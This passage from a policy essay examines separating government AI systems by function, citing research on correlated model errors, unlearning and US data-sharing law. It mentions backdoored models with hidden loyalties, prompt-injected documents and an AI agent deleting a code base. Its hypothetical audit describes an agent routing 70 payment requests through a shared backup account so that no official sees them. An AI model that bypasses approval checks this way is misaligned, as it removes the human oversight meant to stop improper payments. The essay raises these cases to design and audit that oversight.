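Much less is public about how the Chinese government organizes its use of AI. In February 2025, Chinese media reported that Futian, a district of Shenzhen, had introduced 70 "AI employees" that used DeepSeek's models for administrative work. The next month, the South China Morning Post reported that a Chinese military hospital was using DeepSeek, and Reuters later found military procurement notices that named the company's models.

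These reports suggest that civilian and military offices in China use the same family of general models, but they don't show that the systems are joined. DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, so each office can run its own copy with its own files, much as the Pentagon plans to do on its separate networks. The evidence is also weaker than it is for the United States, because a procurement notice shows what an office wanted to buy but not which records or permissions the system received, and there is no Chinese equivalent of the court record in the Anthropic case.

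An assessor who treats a widely shared model as proof of an integrated state will overestimate the rival. The rival can make the same mistake. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military researchers saw the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company's laboratory, as an extension of American state power. If each side wrongly assumes that the other has already integrated, both may integrate in response.

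### Governments that fear their own servants

Rivalry between states does not always undo separation, because many rulers have feared their own officers more than foreign armies. In *Coup-Proofing* (1999), James Quinlivan examined how the governments of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria protected themselves. Each kept a second armed force alongside the regular army, such as Iraq's Republican Guard, and several security agencies that watched the army and one another. The second force only had to be strong and loyal enough to defend the places the regime depended on, so it did not have to match the whole army.

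These governments kept up all this expensive duplication for decades in a region with frequent wars. This is the best historical evidence that states will pay for separation under pressure from rivals.

Separating AI systems could weaken a state's military as well as cost money. Caitlin Talmadge, in *The Dictator's Army* (2015), compared how armies fought under governments whose fear of coups differed, including both sides of the Iran–Iraq War. Rulers who feared coups tended to promote officers for loyalty, restrict training, centralise command and discourage units from sharing information. Discouraging information sharing most closely resembles separating AI systems. Iraq fought poorly for much of the war despite its better equipment. After Iran captured the Faw peninsula in 1986, Saddam Hussein relaxed the controls on selected units, and in April 1988 they retook Faw in under two days.

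Iraq also used chemical weapons and had American intelligence by then, while Iran was exhausted, so the relaxed controls do not fully explain Iraq's success. Several practices also changed together, so it is impossible to tell how much sharing information contributed. Still, the case suggests that a government may keep its forces apart through years of war, then relax that separation when it fears defeat more than it fears its officers.

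Another difference is that coup-proofing protects a ruler from the army, so the ruler wants it. Separation by function between defence, payments and benefits also protects the public from the ruler, who may therefore prefer an integrated system. Some governments are already removing barriers between their departments' data without a foreign rival forcing them to. Quinlivan's evidence therefore supports divisions within the armed forces, such as Forethought's proposal to buy military AI from several suppliers, more than divisions that would limit the head of government.

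### Would competition hand strategic decisions to AI?

In section 27 of *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler gives another reason to expect separation to survive, arguing that competition gives leaders little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. The pressure to let AI act alone is strong in tactical work, such as guiding a missile or trading shares, because speed matters most there. In strategy, quality usually matters more than speed, and an AI system good enough to make an excellent decision could instead propose several excellent options and let people choose. Leaders can also approve plans in advance to allow a fast response, and they generally like to keep their authority.

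The evidence so far mostly fits. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon fought for its own authority over military decisions. One of the two disputed uses, lethal autonomous warfare, is largely tactical. The US Treasury's action against Russia's central bank in 2022 also relied on the kind of advance approval Drexler describes.

Some strategic decisions leave very little time. On 11 September 2001, officials had minutes to decide whether to shoot down an airliner, and they had no advance plan for what was happening. Leaving the choice to humans also becomes harder to justify as AI improves. Suppose officials review 100 equally important recommendations from an AI system and overrule ten. If five of their changes improve the result and five worsen it, their review only adds delay. If the system gets better, so that two of their changes improve the result and eight worsen it, a rival that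 accepts every recommendation will do better.

But the decisions do not all matter equally. If one of the two good interventions stopped a catastrophic mistake, or an order from a system with a hidden loyalty, it could do far more good than the eight bad ones did harm. A government can test Drexler's claim in exercises by recording how often officials overrule the AI, how long they take, and how much each intervention helps or harms the outcome. The scenarios should include some sabotaged recommendations, because ordinary cases alone will make human review look unnecessary.

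Even if Drexler's claim about who makes decisions is right, it supports separation less than it seems to, because separation limits what any one system can see and do. An AI adviser that proposes the best response to an attack may need defence files, payment records and the company register. Ministers could make every decision themselves and still run a fully integrated system. Competition for better advice could therefore end the separation long before anyone gives AI the authority to act.

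### Showing restraint to a rival

If both states would prefer to stay separate, each has to convince the other that it is doing so. Patell and Guest study a harder version of this problem. They ask how the United States could persuade other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that they would have less reason to attack first. They draw on research into signals, meaning actions that make a promise believable because whoever takes them gives something up.

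The table applies their categories to separation.

| Kind of signal | How it works | A possible use for separation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Breaking the promise costs something later | A public law, with regular reports to the legislature | The gain from breaking it may be larger, and voters may not mind |
| Sunk cost | The state pays now, whatever it does later | Buying three independent models | A state that plans to join them later would pay too |
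| Installment cost | The state pays later, whatever it does | Paying officials for years to carry requests between systems | The same |
| Reducible cost | The state pays now and recovers the cost by keeping its word | Housing AI chips in another country, which could seize them | No precedent, and a strong state might take them back |
| Foreclosure guarantee | The state makes a breach impossible | Models that cannot do another function's work | Developers can't yet guarantee this, and rivals could hardly check it |

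All of these share two problems. First, AI may change the balance of power, so a penalty that looks severe to a state now could seem trivial once that state is much stronger. Second, intentions change. A new leader may not feel bound by an old promise, and the same leader may want different things once more power is within reach. A government's position on AI can shift quickly, as the Pentagon's did when it accepted Anthropic's two limits and then demanded their removal.

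Verification is even harder, because a rival would have to believe both that the systems it knows about are separate and that no hidden system joins the functions. Inspectors might confirm the first by examining networks and permissions, but few governments would let a rival's inspectors near their defence and payments systems. Confirming the second might require tracking large amounts of computing across the whole country. Training a model to refuse work outside its function would not prove separation either, because anyone who has the model can cheaply undo such training.

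Inspections could also reveal too much. In the race model, learning about a rival's capability usually raises the danger, though states could be reassured to learn that the rival is being careful. An inspection that proves separation may also show how capable the systems are. States would need a check that reveals the connections between systems but little about the models themselves. For example, an outside body could examine only the messages that cross between networks.

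Separation is easier to promise than the restraint Patell and Guest have in mind, because a state gains much less by breaking the promise. Integrating three offices would rarely give it overwhelming power, so a moderate penalty might be enough to deter it. Patell and Guest find restraint more feasible when rivals are uncertain about a state's abilities and intentions, since partial reassurance may then keep them from acting. But a rival that would integrate on a 1% suspicion, as in the example with a loss of 80, will want far more than partial reassurance.

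A state should choose a level of separation that would be worth keeping even if its rival integrated, which is safer than making separation depend on proof that the rival has done the same. Separate copies of a general model, with fast channels and joint actions approved in advance, are more likely to meet that standard than barriers that add hours to every response.

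## Designing a separation that lasts and noticing when it fails

The four levels of separation guard against different faults, and some are much easier to undo than others. The times in the table are rough estimates for cases where nobody objects.

| Level | What it guards against | What could still affect every function | What undoing it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | A benefits officer, or a thief with that officer's password, reading defence files | An outage, a bad update, a fault in the model or a corrupt administrator | A change of permissions, in minutes |
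| Deployment | Also a crash, a break-in or false information stored in one copy's memory | A bad update, or a fault or secret loyalty in the model | A connection between the copies, in hours or days |
| Tuning | Also mistakes that one function's tuning introduced | Anything already in the base model | Moving every office to one version, in days or weeks |
| Training | Also a fault or secret loyalty from one developer | Weaknesses that the models learned from similar data | Cancelling two contracts, in months |

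A government gets the protection described in the upper rows only if it also puts those measures in place. If it buys three independently trained models but manages them all through one administrator account, anyone who steals that account's password controls every function.

Joining systems is also easier than separating them. Once the payments system has stored defence records, or a developer has trained a model on them, cutting the connection does not remove them.

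Updates can undermine a separation that auditors have approved. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that many AI applications depend on models that an outside supplier maintains and may change without notice. One faulty update could reach three copies of a model on the same day. A government can reduce this risk by securing control over updates in its contracts and installing each update in one function a week before the others.

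### Why separately trained models still fail together

Independent training is the most expensive level of separation, and experiments show that it only partly prevents a fault in one model from appearing in the others.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choice among the wrong answers would have produced 33%. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and two related Llama models agreed on 97% of their shared errors. But more accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9%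 of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. A buyer therefore can't assume that models from different companies will make independent errors.

Almost any model is likely to choose certain wrong answers, so comparing shared errors with random choice can overstate how correlated two models' failures are. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) allowed for this by using other models' answers to estimate how likely each wrong answer was to be chosen. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs of models still shared more errors than chance would explain.

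Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to find models that fail together less. Their method relies on file compression, which saves space by storing repeated patterns only once. If two models' answers take up little more space together than one does alone, the models write in similar patterns. With C standing for compressed length, the distance between answers x and y is

[C(x and y joined) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)] / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

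If each answer compresses to 1,000 bytes and the two together compress to 1,600, the distance is 0.6. Tieman and Markou then removed the part of the distance that came only from which characters the models used. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared error averaged 0.167 for the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 for the pairs that wrote least alike. Differences in what the answers meant had almost no relationship to shared error. The method could help a government draw up a shortlist, but the link between similar writing and shared error is weak, and even the least similar pairs failed together more often than expected by chance.

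Programs that AI models write have the same problem. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. They combined five programs at a time and counted a test as passed if most of the five passed it. This raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the instructions, so giving three copies of one model different instructions is a poor substitute for using different models.

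*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a more encouraging experiment, in which a vote among three AI-written programs cut average failures from about 387 to 131. But it warns that different vendor names are weak evidence of independence, since vendors train on overlapping public text, sometimes build on the same base models and use the same tests. Even fully independent models can fail together if they all receive the same faulty specification, such as a badly drafted regulation.

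The models in all these experiments did the same task, but defence and payments systems rarely do the same task as each other. Their shared weaknesses would matter most when one event affects all the systems, such as an attacker hiding the same malicious instruction in documents that every office reads.

Suppose each of two models has a 2% chance of a serious fault in a year. If the faults are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.04%. If the second model fails in 30% of the cases where the first does, the chance is 0.6%, which is fifteen times as high but still well below the 2% for two copies that always fail together. Independent training would then be useful but might not be worth its cost. In the earlier crisis example, separation was worth its cost only if fewer than 20% of serious faults spread.

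A government can measure the overlap before it buys. If two models take the same T tests, and one fails F₁ of them and the other F₂, independence predicts that both will fail about

F₁ × F₂ / T

of the tests. With 1,000 tests and 80 and 50 failures, that is four. If the models actually share 20 failures, they are far from independent, since chance would very rarely produce more than about eight. Because hard tests defeat most models, the assessor should make this calculation separately for ordinary and difficult cases, as Nogueira and colleagues did. The tests should also include deliberate attacks.

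### Limiting what each model can do

A government can also limit the systems themselves. AI is hardest to control when it combines autonomy, generality and high intelligence, so removing any one of these properties makes a system safer. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins very well, but it cannot act on its own or do anything else. A robotic lawnmower acts on its own but is neither general nor intelligent.

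To limit autonomy, a payments office could run its model in a closed environment where the model can prepare a payment but only an official can release it. This limit is the easiest to audit because the office can list every action the model may take. It also protects against accidents within a single function, such as the one in July 2025 when an AI agent deleted a software company's entire code base.

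Limiting generality is harder. Developers can filter unwanted subjects out of the training data or use "unlearning", which suppresses an ability after training. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that filtering out text about biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning the subject later as post-training methods did. Even the best unlearning methods have withstood only several hundred steps of retraining meant to restore the ability. Both filtering and unlearning can also remove useful knowledge. For example, a payments model that knows nothing about weapons might approve an invoice for missile parts.

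An office can limit intelligence by using a weaker model for simple work, such as summarising a claim. This is often cheaper, but a weak model may still be harmful, because someone can combine several innocent answers into a dangerous one.

None of these methods is always reliable. A limited system may also perform worse than an unlimited one, so competition discourages these methods too. A government should therefore keep its access rules even when a supplier promises that the model retains no knowledge outside its function.

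### What makes a separation hold

Four features make a separation harder to abandon: legal force, access rules built into software, narrow channels, and emergency connections that expire.

Without legal force, a policy lasts only as long as the people in charge want it. Glass–Steagall survived for 66 years partly because no bank could end it alone. The law should state what the systems may not do together, because one that names particular products will soon be out of date.

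Software can block actions that a law can only forbid. A human reviewer who is told not to look something up may do so anyway, but an AI agent without access to the information can't. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a writing system in which one agent drafts a text, a second checks it against the sources, and a third judges the argument without access to the sources. Over 474 tasks, the checking agent found fabricated material in 52% of the drafts it reviewed.

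The example shows that such barriers are practical, but it included no comparison with simple instructions. All the agents also came from one model family, and the system drafted the paper about itself. In a government, an administrator can change the software, so each permission change should require approval from two people in different functions and be recorded in a log that neither can edit.

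Narrow channels let routine work continue, which reduces the temptation to open wider ones. The best channels are fixed forms, each with an owner who can refuse new fields.

A crisis may still require a temporary connection. If officials open ten emergency links a year and forget to close one in five, ten links will still be open after five years. If each link instead closes automatically after 72 hours, it stays open only when someone renews it, which leaves a record. Someone other than the official who asked for the link should decide on renewals, and long ones should require the legislature's consent. The U.S. Congress used a version of this idea with a longer time limit in 1988, when it set an 18-month limit on agreements between agencies to match personal records.

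### American limits on matching personal records

The United States has kept its agencies' records partly apart by law since 1974, when Congress passed the Privacy Act after the Watergate scandal and revelations that the government had spied on its political opponents. Three years later, a federal department was comparing the government's payroll with welfare records to find staff who were claiming money improperly. Ortiz (2022) reports in *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act* that by 1988 a House committee knew of no computer match between sets of records that the Act's limits on disclosure had prevented.

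The 1988 law made matching slower and more visible without forbidding it. Agencies that compare records for benefits or payroll purposes need a written agreement, a cost-benefit analysis and approval from an internal board. They must send the agreement to Congress 30 days before it takes effect. They must also check a result before cutting anyone's benefits, and give that person a chance to contest it. Many matches involve little information. For example, the Justice Department sends the IRS the names and Social Security numbers of people who owe the government money, and gets back their addresses.

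The law has large gaps. It does not cover manual comparisons, and it exempts some matching for law enforcement, intelligence and tax purposes. *Privacy, Trust, and Effective Government* (2026), a report from Congresswoman Trahan's office, argues that agencies have stretched the Privacy Act's "routine use" and "need to know" exceptions until they permit systematic abuse. It adds that the act burdens harmless uses of data as much as dangerous ones, which spreads oversight too thin. Trahan is a critic of the Trump administration, but the report acknowledges that earlier administrations also weakened the act.

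The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14243* (March 2025) aimed to remove "information silos" between agencies. It required agency heads to give designated officials full and prompt access to all unclassified records so they could look for waste, fraud and abuse. Agency heads had 30 days to rescind or modify any guidance that hindered this access. The order overrode conflicting executive orders and presidential rules but could not override statutes, so access still had to be "consistent with law".

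The order gave efficiency as its reason and did not mention a foreign rival. POGO, a government watchdog, argues that the order instead served the administration's deportation goals. On either account, pressure from inside the government was enough to weaken the separation.

*Resisting the Menace of Federal Data Consolidation* (Schwartz and Trujillo, 2026), an article from a digital rights group, describes three waves of consolidation. The first came from DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team. In the second, agencies shared records with ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. In the third, the government tried to use combined data to remove people from state voter rolls.

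The dispute over voter rolls shows that a law can stop the government from centralising data, but that this can take a long time. The government expanded SAVE, a system for checking whether immigrants qualified for benefits, into a tool that could check any American's citizenship. Swenson and Hussein (2026), in *Judge blocks use of federal database to check citizenship*, report that from April 2025 at least 25 states used it to check their voter rolls, and that it scanned at least 67 million registrations. In June 2026 a federal judge ruled the expanded system unlawful because Congress had forbidden the government to centralise such data. By then it had been running for about 14 months, and according to Joffe-Block (2026), in *Federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters is unlawful*, it had wrongly flagged some foreign-born citizens.

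Another dispute concerned tax records that the IRS shared with ICE. Bloomberg Government's *IRS Defends ICE Data Sharing on Appeal, Despite Disclosure Error* (2026) reports that ICE asked about 1.28 million people and the IRS could verify only 47,289 of them. The agreement allowed the IRS to confirm only addresses that ICE already had, but the IRS mistakenly supplied extra address details for less than 5% of the people it verified. That is at most about 2,400 people, but it shows that even a narrow data-sharing agreement can release too much if nobody checks the replies.

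In February 2026, a federal appeals court refused to suspend the IRS's data-sharing agreement with ICE, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Info Sharing for ICE Enforcement Withstands Court Appeal* (2026). That case did not cover how the IRS had actually shared the data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement*. Two lower courts had blocked the sharing in other cases, and in September the same appeals court upheld one of those orders, according to FedScoop. An assessor should therefore examine what passes through a channel as well as the agreement that permits it.

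The American case suggests that guidance can disappear within a month, while a statute can survive but a court may take more than a year to enforce it. Access rules in software would have taken effect sooner, but only if the officials who wanted the data could not change them. Trahan's office proposes a watchdog within the legislature that could see activity logs from agencies' systems. Laws can also change, and a bill to write the order on information silos into law, U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 6749* (2025), went to a House committee that December.

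Joining records does not guarantee efficiency gains either. Agencies can check intended payments against Do Not Pay, a Treasury data system. But *An Overview of the Do Not Pay System* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that some agencies that use it say it does not reduce their improper payments, and it may lack the information needed to judge a particular payment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Centralizing Access to Data to Prevent Improper Payments*, a second presidential order of March 2025 tried to increase the system's use by having agencies complete the steps that the Privacy Act requires, so a government can evidently pursue efficiency by following legal procedures as well as by bypassing them.

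### British ring-fencing

British lawmakers had an estimate of the cost before they required large banks to separate retail from investment banking. After the financial crisis of 2008, the Independent Commission on Banking proposed that these banks put the deposits of households and small businesses in a subsidiary with its own capital and board, protected from losses in investment banking. Parliament passed the law in 2013, and the rules took effect in 2019. Unlike Glass–Steagall, this "ring-fence" let one group own both businesses.

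In 2011 the commission estimated that its whole package, which also included larger reserves against losses, would cost banks £4 billion to £7 billion a year. It put the cost to the economy at only £1 billion to £3 billion, because much of the banks' cost came from losing the benefit of an implicit government guarantee. Similarly, if an AI supplier loses money because it can no longer leave the public to bear the harm from a common failure, that loss should not be counted in full as a cost of separation to society.

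In February 2025 the government raised the threshold for ring-fencing from £25 billion of core deposits to £35 billion and exempted groups that did little trading. Some of this may have been reasonable, since deposits had grown and the exempt groups posed less of the risk that the law addressed. But in July the government announced another review as part of a programme to promote growth. Changes to thresholds and exemptions can thus weaken a legal separation while the main rule stays in place, so an assessor should track how much activity the rule still covers.

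### Warning signs and the records that show them

A separation can fail without anyone deciding to end it. The table lists common signs of this and the records where an assessor could find them.

| Warning sign | Record to request | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency exceptions that never end | The register of emergency links, with start and expiry times | Repeated renewals, especially with the same reason copied each time |
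| Shared memory or credentials | The accounts and data stores that each system uses | Any account or store that appears on two lists |
| One coordinating agent above all the systems | Each agent's tools and permissions | An agent that can read or act in several functions |
| Staff cuts that remove human checks | Staffing tables and the time taken for each approval | Approvals within seconds, or almost no refusals |
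| Channels that grow wider | Every past version of each form | New fields, or a box for free text |
| Suppliers that become more alike | Contracts and the model versions in use | Two vendors selling versions of the same base model |

American agencies already publish some records of this kind. The Social Security Administration's *Computer Matching Programs* lists the agency's active matching agreements, including one with the Defense Manpower Data Center whose public notice dates from April 2024. Agreements last at most 18 months, so this one would have expired in late 2025 unless it was renewed. The list has been updated since then, as it includes a notice from March 2026, so an assessor would ask to see the renewal. A missing record can also be a warning. Joffe-Block reports that the government expanded SAVE without first following the procedure for notifying the public.

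### A short audit

Lee and colleagues recommend setting out the case for a system's safety as claims, the evidence for them and the arguments that connect the two. An audit can use the same structure. In a hypothetical example, a government runs three systems from three vendors and makes one main claim, that no AI system can both read defence files and cause a payment without an official's approval. The auditors examine five records.

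Officials opened 12 emergency links during the year. Nine closed within 72 hours, and three are still open. Officials have renewed one of them 40 times, always for the same reason, so a three-day exception has lasted about four months.

In one week, the defence system's log shows 1,240 payment requests sent, but the payments system's log shows 1,310 received from defence, so 70 requests arrived by a different route.

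One account, which belongs to a backup program, appears on both the defence list and the payments list. An AI agent in the defence system had used it to send the 70 requests directly, without any official seeing them.

An assistant in a minister's office has permission to read defence files and benefits records and to submit payment requests. An official must still approve each payment, so the assistant does not disprove the claim, but the claim now depends heavily on that official's judgement.

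**Approvals.** A year ago, 20 officials handled 1,800 payment requests a day from all sources, which allowed five minutes per request in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. Six officials now handle the same number, which leaves 90 seconds per request. Refusals have fallen from 4% to 1%. The requests may have improved, so the auditors plant 50 improper ones to check. Officials stop 20 of them, compared with 45 in the previous year's test.

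The government did buy three independent models, but the claim is false because of the backup account. The problem was visible only when the two message logs were compared. This comparison works only if the agents in each system cannot access the other system's log.

The government should give the backup program a separate account for each system that same day. It should also close the three emergency links. If the oldest link serves a permanent need, a fixed form should replace it. The assistant can keep its access to files if it loses the power to submit payment requests.

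Restoring the human check doesn't have to mean rehiring 14 people. If 1,200 of the daily requests are for small, routine sums, the payments system could approve those automatically, leaving each official 100 requests a day, with four and a half minutes for each. The system would also need a daily limit for each recipient, or someone could split a large payment into small ones. A month later, the auditors should plant another 50 improper requests, including some split payments, to test whether the officials and the new limit catch them.
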